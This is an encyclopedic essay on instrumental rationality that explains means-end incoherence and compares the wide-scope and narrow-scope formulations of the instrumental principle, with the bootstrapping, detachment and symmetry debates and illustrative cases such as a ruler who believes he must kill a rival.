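# Wide-scope and narrow-scope instrumental rationality: whether an agent must take the means to its ends

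## Ends, means and instrumental incoherence

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality that concerns taking suitable means to one's ends. Many philosophers regard it as the least controversial part, but they disagree about exactly what it requires.

Suppose a student intends to pass a test on Friday and believes that she will pass only if she intends to study, but she does not intend to study. Philosophers call this means-end incoherence, or instrumental incoherence, and most agree that it is a rational failing. They disagree about what she must do. On the narrow-scope reading, she must intend to study, while on the wide-scope reading, she may instead give up her intention to pass or her belief that passing requires intending to study.

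Discussion usually starts from Kant's remark, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, now better known as the *Groundwork*), that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason decides his conduct". He was discussing hypothetical imperatives, which bind a person only given some purpose of hers, whereas the categorical imperatives of morality bind her whatever her purposes. The force of a hypothetical imperative does not depend on whether the purpose is good. Kant observed that a physician's precepts for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal value in this respect, since each serves its purpose perfectly.

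Kant thought the principle needed no special explanation because it is "analytical", meaning that it follows from what willing an end is. If I will something as my own effect, I already think of myself as causing it, and so as using the means. In his example, we have to learn from mathematics that we bisect a line by drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. But someone who knows that this is the only way, and who fully wills to bisect the line, wills to draw the arcs.

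Taken literally, this rules out a student who wills to pass but not to study, because not willing to study would show that she never willed to pass. Yet Kant called the principle an imperative, and on his view imperatives apply only to a will that can fail to follow them, which excludes a holy will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) therefore suggests a weaker reading, on which rationality requires whoever wills the end to will the means, though some people don't. The entry also adopts a correction from Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, that the principle should concern the means the agent *believes* necessary. Failing to will a means one wrongly thinks indispensable is incoherent, but failing to will a means one has never heard of is not.

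### Intending, wanting and predicting

An end here is something an agent intends to do or bring about, not merely something the agent wants. A man can coherently want a BMW, know that only a certain kind of job would pay for one, and have no intention of taking such a job. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes a sharper conflict. You want to finish a paper tonight, but you also want to see a film that is showing for the last time. Whatever you do, you will fail to take the means to something you want, and that does not make you irrational. But it would be irrational to intend to do both, or to intend to work on the paper and take no means to doing so.

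Intentions also differ from beliefs about what one will do. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) explain the difference in terms of what should change when an attitude doesn't match the world. Someone who believes that she has been shopping, and discovers that she hasn't, should drop the belief. But if she intends to go shopping on Wednesday and hasn't gone yet, she should keep the intention and go on Wednesday.

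A dentist predicts that pulling a tooth will hurt without intending that it hurt. An agent can also intend to do something without predicting that he will do it. Michael Bratman, who defends the view that intentions are attitudes in their own right, describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that he tends to go on autopilot once he is riding. The cyclist may intend to stop without believing that he will. He is still incoherent in the same way as the student if he thinks that, to stop there, he must intend to turn off the main road, and he doesn't intend to.

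Not everyone accepts cases like this one. Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, distinguishes doxasticism, on which intending to act is or at least involves believing that one will do so, from conativism, on which it need not involve that belief. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends a simpler view, on which an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Any of these views has to allow for the difference between intending to buy the BMW and merely wanting it, and the definition below relies on little more than that difference.

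The student's intention also concerns the future, and she can have it before she has done anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of intention, this caused trouble for Donald Davidson. He had treated talk of the intention with which someone acts as a way of redescribing the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief. He later saw that this account does not easily extend to intentions for the future, such as the student's, where there is no action yet to redescribe.

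### Reasons, coherence and what having an end involves

Someone who asks whether the student must intend to study could be asking one of three questions. The first is whether her intention to pass gives her a reason to study, or even makes it the case that she ought to. The second is whether her current attitudes are coherent. The third is what it is to have an end, and whether a person who doesn't intend the means really has the end. These questions can have different answers, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

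*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) begins by asking whether adopting an end gives someone any reason to perform an act necessary for it. The paper notes that there are grounds for answering no. One of Way's examples shows why the answer cannot be a simple yes. Suppose a student believes that she will pass only if she cheats. She should not cheat, and her decision to pass does not change that.

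The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a more lurid case, adapted from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that the most violent way is with a cleaver, and does not intend to use a cleaver. Jo is incoherent, but it would be strange to infer that Jo has a strong reason to pick up the cleaver. If that inference were good, anyone could acquire a strong reason for any act, however vile, just by adopting an end that seemed to require it. Darwall's answer was that this sort of irrationality need not consist in ignoring a reason and can instead consist in having attitudes that clash.

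Even when the end is harmless, an agent can have a coherent intention but no reason to act on it. Suppose a woman intends to drink a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic coheres with her other attitudes. But if her reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix that drink.

An agent may be incoherent without having any single attitude that their reasons forbid. Suppose your reasons permit but don't require you to go to the supermarket today, and your evidence supports the belief that you must get on your bike to get there. Then it is fine to intend to go and to have that belief, and apparently also fine not to intend to get on the bike, because the trip is optional. Yet the combination is incoherent. Niko Kolodny and Errol Lord have both replied that adopting an intention can change your reasons, so that once you decide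 to go, you do have to intend to get on the bike. If they are right, your reasons do forbid one of the attitudes in this example.

An observer can recognize instrumental incoherence while knowing very little about the agent. Suppose a woman intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it. An observer who knows only these three things can tell that she is incoherent. To judge whether she has good reason to intend to go, the observer would need to know more, such as her chances of succeeding there, the cost, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. Two observers who disagree about whether medicine is worth pursuing can therefore agree that she is incoherent.

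Having an end may already involve intending the means. Kant's word "analytical" suggests that it does, and a few recent philosophers, including Stephen Finlay, defend the view that means-end incoherence is conceptually impossible. The problem with this view is that a requirement of coherence would then forbid nothing, and, as Wallace and Kiesewetter remark in a discussion of decision theory, an "ought" that nobody could possibly violate is not really an "ought".

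Some cases also look like clear instances of instrumental incoherence. John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that his only escape involves intending to go through the open window. Instead, he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. Nothing he believes is false, so his failure is not a mistake about the facts. Someone who sides with Finlay can reply that the singing shows he never intended to live, and his cheerfulness gives the reply some force. The reply is less plausible for people who fail, through grief, depression or distraction, to do what they know their plans call for.

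### Testing the definition

Instrumental incoherence involves intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. Believing only that the means would achieve the end is not enough. A man who intends to go to Alaska may believe that flying would get him there and still coherently not intend to fly, because he thinks the sea route is cheaper and intends to take that.

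Some philosophers think this restriction leaves out too much. Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood want a theory that also covers desires and non-necessary means, and Sergio Tenenbaum's theory starts from intentional action instead of intention. They may well be right that instrumental rationality covers more, but rules about non-necessary means are hard to state strictly because, unlike with necessary means, the agent has alternatives. It is often irrational to pass over the best means to one's end, yet, as Way points out, a traveller from London to Paris may sensibly skip the flight and take a roundabout route to visit friends.

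Instrumental incoherence depends on whether the agent believes that she will achieve her end only if she intends the means. Believing that the means is necessary isn't enough. Suppose a dentist intends to remove your tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing you pain. She need not intend to cause the pain, because she may believe that she will get the tooth out whether or not she intends it. But she presumably believes that she will remove the tooth only if she intends to use her instruments, so she is incoherent if she doesn't intend to use them.

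*An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) quotes a gentler example of the same thing from Broome. You intend to fly to Venice tomorrow, and to do so you will have to wake at six. Your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning. You don't need to intend to wake at six, since you believe you will anyway.

Broome argues that the same holds when the means is something you do, and not something that happens to you, like waking. He takes his case from Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine, and believes that the dose she must give will kill the patient as a side effect. She also intends to admit a new patient, but there are no spare beds, and she believes that she can admit anyone only by killing someone already there. Her plan may be wrong in other ways, but she can be coherent without intending to kill a patient, because she believes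 that she will kill one in any case. Núñez knows of no one who denies the verdict in cases like these.

Broome's own version accordingly includes two beliefs that the agent holds. The first is that the means is "implied" by the end: if the means did not come about, then because of that the end would not. The second is that the means is "up to" her: if she did not now intend the means, then because of that it would not come about. Waking at six is implied by the trip to Venice but is not up to the traveller, because the donkey does the waking.

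The word "now" in Broome's formulation also matters. Suppose a beginning graduate student intends to earn a doctorate, and believes that once she has finished the dissertation she will have to intend to submit some final paperwork. She has no such intention yet, but she may trust that she will form it when the time comes, and that doesn't seem incoherent. To be incoherent, an agent must believe that she has to intend the means *now*. Joseph Raz has pointed out that this makes opportunities for means-end incoherence rather rare. The student with the test on Friday is coherent on Monday if she thinks she can wait until Thursday to decide. She becomes incoherent when she believes she can't put the decision off any longer and still doesn't make it.

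The last difficulty is that people believe things without being certain of them. A woman believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she is unwilling to do, but she also thinks there is a very small chance that she could make it by bike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the example, credits Núñez with the argument that she may still intend to arrive on time. If that is right, she can intend the end, believe that a certain means is necessary, and not intend that means, without being irrational.

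The entry suggests that she may have the *goal* of arriving on time but not the intention. This is hard to maintain, because she can work out the quickest route, leave at once, pedal as hard as she can, and turn down anything that would delay her. Apart from the theft, that is everything one would expect of someone who intends to be on time. If she still doesn't count as intending it, that is presumably because she doesn't expect to succeed, and Bratman's bookstore case was supposed to show that intending does not require such an expectation. It seems better to let her have the intention and to tighten the belief, so that the definition covers only agents who treat the matter as settled and are not also working on an outside chance. The student is such an agent, since she has no plan for passing unprepared.

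With that understood, an agent is means-end incoherent at a time *t* if, at *t*, all of the following hold:

- she intends to E;
- she believes that she will E only if she intends, at *t*, to M;
- she does not intend to M.

If I stands for "intends" and B for "believes", an agent is instrumentally incoherent when I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M)) ∧ ¬I(M). All three conditions must hold at the same time, because a student who intended on Monday to pass, but had lost interest by the time she needed to study, was never incoherent.

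A more restrictive version changes the last condition, so that the agent *refuses* to intend M. Someone who has overlooked the gap in her plans is incoherent on the version above but not on this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement that anyone who meets the definition violates some requirement. It is much less clear which requirement she violates and whether she ought to comply with it.

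### Three ways out

The incoherence consists of three conditions holding at once, so it ends when any one of them stops holding. The student can form the intention to study. She can give up the intention to pass, perhaps because she decides the course isn't worth it. Or she can stop believing that she will pass only if she intends to study, say because she finds last year's paper and discovers she already knows the answers. Kant noticed the second option, writing that with a hypothetical imperative we are "free from the precept if we give up the purpose". Philosophers dispute whether all three ways out are equally rational.

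Coming to believe falsely that she intends to study won't help her. Adopting the further end of being instrumentally rational won't help either, because she isn't applying instrumental rationality to the ends she already has, and if she doesn't apply it to those, she won't apply it to the new one.

An agent can become coherent without coming any closer to doing what she ought. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, but she does not intend to poison it. She knows she ought to give up the murder, but instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee. She still seems to have satisfied some requirement, because her intentions now fit her beliefs about how to carry them out. But she became coherent by moving further from what her reasons support and from what she knows she ought to do.

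## The wide-scope and narrow-scope principles

Philosophers have two main proposals about which rational requirement a means-end incoherent agent violates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose he does not intend to kill anyone, which makes him incoherent in the same way as the student who won't study. Let E stand for staying in power, M for killing the rival, and R for "rationality requires that". I and B again stand for "intends" and "believes".

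On the narrow-scope principle, if an agent intends to E and believes that she will E only if she intends to M, then rationality requires her to intend to M:

[I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))] → R(I(M))

On the wide-scope principle, rationality requires her to be such that, if she intends to E and believes that she will E only if she intends to M, then she intends to M:

R([I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))] → I(M))

The formulas differ only in the position of R. An operator's scope is the part of the formula it governs. In the narrow-scope formula R governs only I(M), while in the wide-scope formula it governs the whole conditional. In English the scope is often unclear. In "If you intend to stay in power, you must intend to kill him", the word "must" is in the second half of the sentence, but a listener could take it to govern the whole sentence.

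The arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. One can therefore also write the wide-scope principle as a disjunction or as a prohibition:

R(¬I(E) ∨ ¬B(E → I(M)) ∨ I(M))

R¬(I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M)) ∧ ¬I(M))

The prohibition rules out exactly the combination that defines means-end incoherence. The disjunction lists the three ways to avoid it, any one of which satisfies the requirement.

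An intermediate principle leaves the belief outside R but keeps the end inside:

B(E → I(M)) → R(I(E) → I(M))

As long as the ruler believes that he will stay in power only if he intends the killing, this principle requires him either to intend it or to give up power. It does not count a change of belief as a way of complying, which is attractive if beliefs should follow the evidence. The ruler may decide that power isn't worth a murder, but the horror of murder is not evidence that he could keep power without one. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, states the wide-scope view without mentioning belief, as an "ought" that governs the conditional "if have end E, then take means M to E". His version assumes that M really is a means to E, so it does not cover a ruler who is wrong about what he has to do.

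### Where the principles agree and differ

The ruler may have or lack each of the three attitudes, which gives eight combinations.

| Intends to stay in power | Believes he will only if he intends to kill | Intends to kill | Narrow-scope | Intermediate | Wide-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | No | Violated | Violated | Violated |
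| Yes | No | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Satisfied |
| Yes | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | No | Does not apply | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| No | No | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Satisfied |
| No | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Satisfied |

The ruler violates all three principles in the same case, when he has the end and the belief but does not intend to kill. Anyone who violates one of the principles violates the other two, so examples of incoherent people can't show which principle is correct.

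The principles differ in how they treat people who are coherent. If the ruler decides to abdicate, but still believes that he could have stayed in power only by intending the murder, he satisfies the wide-scope and intermediate principles, and the narrow-scope principle stops applying to him. If instead he learns that his rival would happily accept a post as ambassador, and so no longer believes the murder is necessary, he satisfies the wide-scope principle and the other two stop applying. Schroeder and other critics object that giving up an end looks more like escaping a requirement than satisfying it.

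The wide-scope principle is easy to satisfy, since seven of the eight combinations do so. For example, a ruler who has lost interest in power but plans to kill his rival out of spite satisfies it, because he isn't means-end incoherent, despite his other serious faults.

The wide-scope requirement also applies to everyone, whatever they intend, and Schroeder thinks this makes it harder to explain. On the narrow-scope principle, the ruler is under a requirement that most people are not under, and his end can explain why. But nobody's ends can help to explain a requirement that applies to all agents no matter what they are like. Wide-scopers can reply that the requirement not to hold contradictory beliefs is just as universal, and that few people think some particular belief must explain it. This reply seems fair, although it leaves open what does explain either requirement.

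### Detachment

The practical difference between the principles lies in what follows once we know the ruler's attitudes. The narrow-scope principle is a conditional, so modus ponens applies to it:

1. [I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))] → R(I(M))
2. I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))
3. So, R(I(M))

Rationality requires the ruler to intend to kill his rival. Philosophers call this step detachment, since it separates an unconditional requirement from a conditional one. Modus ponens does not license the same step from the wide-scope principle, because there the conditional stands inside R. To reach R(I(M)) from it, one would need a further axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls factual detachment:

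If p, and R(p → q), then R(q).

Most philosophers in this debate reject the axiom of factual detachment, with good reason. On the usual logics of requirement, R(p → p) holds for any p, since every statement implies itself. So if the ruler intends to stay in power, factual detachment implies that rationality requires him to intend this, just because he already does. Broome argued similarly that if believing something were enough to make its consequences reasonable to believe, every belief would make itself reasonable, because every proposition entails itself.

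James Forrester's gentle murder paradox, an example in Shackel's *Scope or focus?* (2018), raises the same trouble for "ought". The premises are that if you murder your aunt, you ought to murder her gently, and that you are going to murder her. It seems to follow that you ought to murder her gently and, since you can't murder her gently without murdering her, that you ought to murder her. A wide-scope reading of the first premise blocks the inference to "you ought to murder her gently". On that reading, you ought to be such that, if you murder your aunt, you do it gently, and you can comply by not murdering her.

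Schroeder gives a homelier explanation of why the wide-scope principle doesn't detach. If you ought to buy a gallon of milk and the shop stocks only brand A, you ought to buy brand A. But if it stocks two brands, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A, only that you ought to buy one or the other. The ruler likewise has more than one way to comply. (Joseph Raz argues that reasons, unlike oughts, do carry over to each of the ways of complying, which would cause trouble for wide-scopers even without factual detachment.)

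A more modest axiom is much harder to reject:

If R(p), and R(p → q), then R(q).

Here rationality must require p, and the truth of p alone isn't enough. If rationality required the ruler to intend to stay in power and to believe that this depends on his intending the killing, then it would require him to intend the killing, even on the wide-scope principle. The same holds for "ought". If someone ought to intend to rescue a child, and ought to believe that she will succeed only if she intends to swim, then a wide-scope ought together with the modest axiom implies that she ought to intend to swim. So on the wide-scope reading a good end can still support its means, but an end doesn't support its means merely because someone has it.

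All this assumes that the requirement concerns attitudes held at a single time. If the requirement were instead either not to have both the end and the belief at noon or to intend the killing by one o'clock, a ruler who had both at noon could then comply only by intending the killing. A requirement to intend it would plausibly detach after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this goes against the spirit of the wide-scope view, and that philosophers dispute whether any wide-scope requirement spread over time can avoid this result.

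### The bootstrapping argument

The narrow-scope principle lets us detach a requirement to intend a murder. That may already seem objectionable, but the main argument against the principle also needs an assumption about what people ought to do.

1. The ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will stay in power only if he intends to kill his rival.
2. If he has that intention and that belief, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
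3. So, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
4. If rationality requires someone to intend something, she ought to intend it.
5. So, the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.
6. But it is not the case that he ought to intend to kill his rival.

If this reasoning were sound up to line 5, the ruler could make it true that he ought to intend a murder just by adopting an end that required one. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, cites a 1981 article by Bratman for this problem of "bootstrap rationality". Line 1 describes the case, and lines 3 and 5 follow from the lines before them. So one must give up the narrow-scope principle in line 2, the link between rationality and ought in line 4, or the moral judgement in line 6.

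A few philosophers might give up line 6. Some theories hold that what you ought to do is whatever would best satisfy your strongest desires, given what you believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that he must press a certain button to do it. On these theories, he ought to intend to press the button, and a ruler who wants power above all else may be in the same position.

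This doesn't save the narrow-scope principle, though, because people sometimes intend things that don't serve their strongest desires. In the encyclopedia's other example, a man's strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to have a smoke. He believes that lighting up is a necessary means to that. Even on the desire-based theory, he ought not to intend to light up, or at least it isn't true that he ought to. But lines 2 and 4 together imply that he ought to. So the bootstrapping problem arises even for people who think all reasons come from desires.

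Wide-scopers reject line 2 and can keep line 4. On their view, the ruler ought to give up his intention to stay in power, or revise his belief, or intend the killing. It doesn't follow that he ought to intend the killing, and his other reasons can settle which of the three he should do. Presumably he should give up power if he really can't keep it without a murder.

On a weaker narrow-scope principle, having the end and the belief gives the ruler only *a* reason to intend the killing. Way (2010), in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, considers someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she must stand in line to do so. If she ought not to be at the fair at all, it is false that she ought to intend to stand in line, but it is less implausible that she has some reason to. Way objects that the weaker principle can't explain why there is definitely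 something wrong with her if she intends to ride and doesn't intend to stand in line. People often don't intend things they have some reason to intend, and there need be nothing wrong with them.

In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder defends the principle that anyone with an end has a reason to take the necessary means to it. He thinks we should distrust our intuition that a would-be axe murderer has no reason at all to practise his swing. When someone says there is a reason to do something, we assume she means a fairly weighty one, so claims about very weak reasons sound false even when they are true. His example is that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds absurd, slightly less so when he explains that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and less again when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you should give it no weight.

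Schroeder also argues that a fact can weaken a reason without eliminating it. If you see Tom come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off cackling, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. Learning that he has an identical twin weakens that reason. Learning that there is a third identical sibling weakens it further, so the twin can't have eliminated it. Discovering that Tom was acting in a film seems to eliminate it, but Schroeder suggests that this may be only the limiting case, where the reason has hardly any weight. Perhaps the wickedness of an end affects the reason to take the means in the same way.

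These arguments make it less obvious that the ruler has no reason to kill. But they make it tolerable to say that he has a reason by treating that reason as tiny, and the smaller the reason, the less it can explain why he is irrational when he ignores it. Schroeder's own view concerns desires, and he is unsure what to think about the principle when ends are intentions.

### Giving up the link between rationality and ought

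Kolodny, who defended narrow-scope requirements in 2005, rejects line 4. He distinguishes the "ought" of rationality from the "ought" of reasons, and he takes the bootstrapping argument to show that a rational requirement doesn't entail that one ought to comply with it. Many other requirements are similar. For example, a code of honour may require a man to fight a duel although he ought to stay at home. On Kolodny's view, rationality can require the ruler to intend the killing even though he has no reason to intend it.

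This reply blocks the argument completely, but it has drawbacks. If there need not be any reason to comply with a rational requirement, we need another explanation of why calling the ruler irrational is a criticism of him. The reply also means that rationality will conflict with what people ought to do whenever they have a bad enough end. The conflict needn't last, however, because the ruler is required to intend the killing only while he has the end and the belief. If he abdicates, as he should, the requirement lapses.

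Schroeder, who had also argued for a narrow-scope reading in 2004, later proposed a way to keep the word "ought". In *Means-end coherence, stringency, and subjective reasons* (2009), he distinguishes an objective ought, which depends on the facts, from a subjective ought, which depends on the agent's beliefs. The woman who mistakes petrol for gin objectively ought not to drink it, but she subjectively ought to if drinking it would be the thing to do were it gin. Schroeder thinks we mostly use the objective ought to give advice and the subjective ought to praise and blame. A well-informed and benevolent bystander would advise the ruler to give up his plans, so it isn't true that he objectively ought to intend the killing, but it may be true that he subjectively ought to. On this reply, line 4 is true if its "ought" is subjective and line 6 is true if its "ought" is objective, so there is no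 contradiction.

The proposal comes from A. C. Ewing's treatment of conscience. Ewing held that you subjectively ought to do what you believe you objectively ought to do. This explains why it sounds like a platitude that you ought to do what you believe you ought to do. If "ought" had the same sense throughout, the platitude would imply that nobody could be wrong about what she ought to do. Schroeder generalizes Ewing's idea into the test that you subjectively ought to do something if and only if you have beliefs which, if true, would make it the case that you objectively ought to do it. The woman with the petrol passes because she believes the bottle contains gin, and if it did, she objectively ought to drink it.

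The ruler doesn't obviously pass this test. He believes that he will stay in power only if he intends the killing, and this could be true even if it is false that he ought to intend it. Schroeder shows that a much weaker assumption also leads back to the bootstrapping problem. If the ruler has an opinion about every factual question, is certain of all his beliefs, and is always right, it is hard to see how what he subjectively ought to do could differ from what he objectively ought to do. So if he subjectively ought to intend the killing, he objectively ought to as well.

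Schroeder's answer relies on an assumption about the nature of intention. It would be enough to assume that intending to stay in power involves believing that one ought to stay in power. The ruler would then have a false belief, so he wouldn't be right about everything. If his beliefs about what he ought to do and what doing it requires were both true, then it would plausibly be true that he ought to intend the killing, so he would pass the test.

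In its simple form, this assumption seems too strong. A shopper facing two equally good tins of beans may intend to take the one on the left without believing that she ought to take that one. The ruler might think that he ought to abdicate but intend to stay anyway. He would still be incoherent if he ignored the means, so an adequate account has to apply to him too. Schroeder's reply to the bootstrapping argument therefore depends on a more careful account of what intending involves.

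Wide-scopers can also appeal to the agent's point of view. Way holds that, roughly, rationality requires the attitudes you ought to have relative to your beliefs, and he pairs this account with a requirement on the combination of end and means. So the idea that rationality depends on an agent's beliefs does not by itself favour the narrow-scope principle.

### From Hill to Broome

The wide-scope reading entered the recent literature through work on Kant. In *The Hypothetical Imperative* (1973), Thomas Hill stated the principle behind particular hypothetical imperatives as the disjunction that one must take the means or give up the end. Patricia Greenspan's *Conditional Oughts and Hypothetical Imperatives* (1975) is another early source. Greenspan also drew attention to what happens when the agent cannot give up the end.

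Stephen Darwall used the idea in *Impartial Reason* (1983) to resist the theory that all reasons depend on the agent's desires or ends. One argument for that theory is that our ends must give us reasons, because it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends. Darwall answered it with the case of the cleaver, and he called the coherence requirement that the would-be killer violates a principle of "relative rationality". He likewise treated decision theory's rule that one should maximize expected utility as a demand that one's choices fit one's preferences and degrees of confidence.

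Much of the later debate responds to Broome's *Normative requirements* (1999). Broome argued that philosophers had made mistakes by confusing reasons with a different relation, normative requirement, and that this relation governs correct reasoning. On his proposal, as *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* explains it, wanting to poison your rich aunt normatively requires you to give her cyanide. This implies only that you ought, if you want to poison her, to give her cyanide. It does not imply that if you want to poison her, you ought to give her cyanide.

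Broome's relation runs from the end to the means, but the formula it implies does not preserve that direction. R(p → q) is equivalent to R(¬q → ¬p), so the wide-scope formula does not distinguish between intending the means because one has the end and dropping the end because one doesn't intend the means. Anyone who thinks this distinction matters has to explain it with something other than scope.

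Some accounts are hard to classify. Schroeder lists Korsgaard's 1997 article on instrumental reason among wide-scope accounts, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same article as an example of the narrow-scope view.

Some wide-scopers have come to doubt the link between rationality and ought. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) asks whether you necessarily have any reason to do what rationality requires of you, and finds no satisfactory argument that you do. Way goes further and concedes that what rationality requires of you need not be something you ought to do, though he still defends a wide-scope view. These doubts considerably weaken the bootstrapping argument, which counts against the narrow-scope principle only if line 4 is true. Wide-scopers who give up line 4 must rely instead on the claim that the ruler would be responding rationally if he gave up power,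 and that a requirement to intend the killing wrongly leaves out this response.

### What "must" sentences mean

Scope is a feature of sentences, and the case for either principle can seem to depend on how people talk. Shackel compares two conditionals: if Fred is starving, you ought to feed him, and if you want to kill your aunt for her money, you ought to poison her. Nobody objects to inferring from the first conditional, and the fact that Fred is starving, that you ought to feed him. But it is plainly wrong to infer from the second, and the fact that you want to kill your aunt for her money, that you ought to poison her. The usual diagnosis is that "ought" has narrow scope in the conditional about Fred and wide scope in the conditional about the aunt.

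Shackel thinks this gets the explanation backwards. We knew the conclusion about the aunt was a mistake, not a surprising moral discovery, before we thought about syntax. He suggests we were relying on our knowledge of the norms themselves. Fred's starving is enough to make it true that you ought to feed him, but wanting to kill your aunt would make it true that you ought to poison her only if you ought to want to kill her. If he is right, the formulas represent a difference between kinds of norm but don't explain it.

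Conditionals such as "If you intend to stay in power, you must intend to kill him" also cause a problem for wide-scopers. Many wide-scopers have claimed that such sentences really express the wide-scope principle, despite appearances, but many philosophers of language reject this account of conditionals. According to Worsnip (2015) in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*, wide-scopers then seem to have to abandon their view of rationality, accept an implausible theory of meaning, or hold that ordinary speakers are massively mistaken.

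One way to avoid this is to state the requirement without a conditional. Rationality prohibits the ruler from intending to stay in power and believing that this depends on his intending the killing, while not intending the killing. Because this formulation contains no "if" outside the content of his belief, it doesn't depend on any theory of how "if" and "must" interact. But the formulation doesn't explain why the ordinary sentence sounds true.

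Worsnip's solution is that the fundamental requirements of rationality are wide-scope, and that these often make narrow-scope sentences true. He appeals to a standard contextualist account, on which the meaning of words like "must" depends on the possibilities under consideration. On one version of this account, an "if" clause narrows those possibilities. Seven of the eight combinations in the table satisfy the wide-scope principle. The "if" clause in "If you intend to stay in power and believe that this depends on your intending to kill him, you must intend to kill him" leaves only one of the seven, in which the ruler does intend to kill. So the sentence is true, although no narrow-scope requirement makes it true.

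Suppose the ruler does have that intention and that belief, and asks an adviser what he must do. If they take it for granted that he will stay, "You must intend to kill him" may still be true. But if he is asking whether to stay at all, abdication is a possibility, and the adviser's statement is false.

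## Whether every way out of incoherence is equally rational

The wide-scope principle treats the student's three ways out of incoherence alike. She can intend to study, give up on passing, or lose her belief about the means. Philosophers call this equal treatment the principle's symmetry, and both sides of the debate have tried to use it in their arguments.

Wide-scopers regard symmetry as an advantage, because sometimes the agent's mistake lies in the attitudes she already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she doesn't intend to do what she believes she ought to do, she is akratic. A narrow-scope requirement against akrasia would require her to intend to extinguish all human life. A wide-scope requirement also lets her comply by dropping the belief, which is obviously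 better. Beliefs about means can be just as bad. If the ruler thinks he must kill his rival only because he is paranoid, he would do well to drop that belief.

Critics reply that the ways out are usually not on a par. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, giving up the belief about the means seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means, and giving up the end seems more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. The first objection is that the wide-scope principle permits a bad way of becoming coherent. The second is that even if giving up the end is perfectly sensible, someone who does so has not done what rationality required of her. An answer to one objection may therefore not answer the other.

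### Wishful thinking

Suppose the student hates studying. On Tuesday, without seeing last year's paper or learning anything new about the test, she stops believing that she has to study for it. She is now coherent and satisfies the wide-scope principle, but she became coherent through wishful thinking.

Schroeder presses this objection mainly with akrasia. Suppose a man believes that he ought to visit his mother in hospital but isn't going to. He might follow his conscience and go. Or he might decide that, since he isn't going, he can't have been obliged to, which Schroeder calls the vice of rationalization. Schroeder complains that on the wide-scope view the second response is exactly as good as the first. A similar contrast arises with means and ends. It is resolute to take the means because one is pursuing the end, and irresolute to abandon the end because one isn't going to take the means.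 It looks worse than either to conclude, from the fact that one isn't going to take the means, that it isn't necessary.

Way replies in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* that these contrasts concern basing, the relation between an attitude and the other attitudes because of which the agent holds it. Any theory of rationality needs rules about basing. A man may have excellent evidence that his business will succeed, but believe that it will only because he can't bear the alternative. He isn't rational in holding this belief, even though his evidence makes it a rational one to hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brunero and Broome also hold that separate permissions and prohibitions govern basing. A wide-scoper can therefore agree that the student did something irrational on Tuesday, because she broke a rule about basing even though she satisfied the means-end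 requirement.

Schroeder's objection assumes that satisfying a wide-scope requirement is enough to make a response reasonable. Way denies this. On his version of the wide-scope view, anyone who violates the requirement is irrational, but someone who satisfies it may still be irrational in other ways.

The student's wishful thinking doesn't violate the narrow-scope principle either, because the principle no longer applies to her once she loses the belief. Nor would it help to add that her evidence supported the belief. Suppose the test is famously easy and she never had any grounds for thinking she needed to study. Then she ought to have dropped the belief, and her attitudes after Tuesday are the ones she ought to have. Something has still gone wrong if she dropped it because she hates studying. Way makes the same point about rationalization. Since her resulting attitudes are faultless, only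 a rule about how she arrived at them can explain what went wrong, and narrow-scopers need such rules as much as wide-scopers do.

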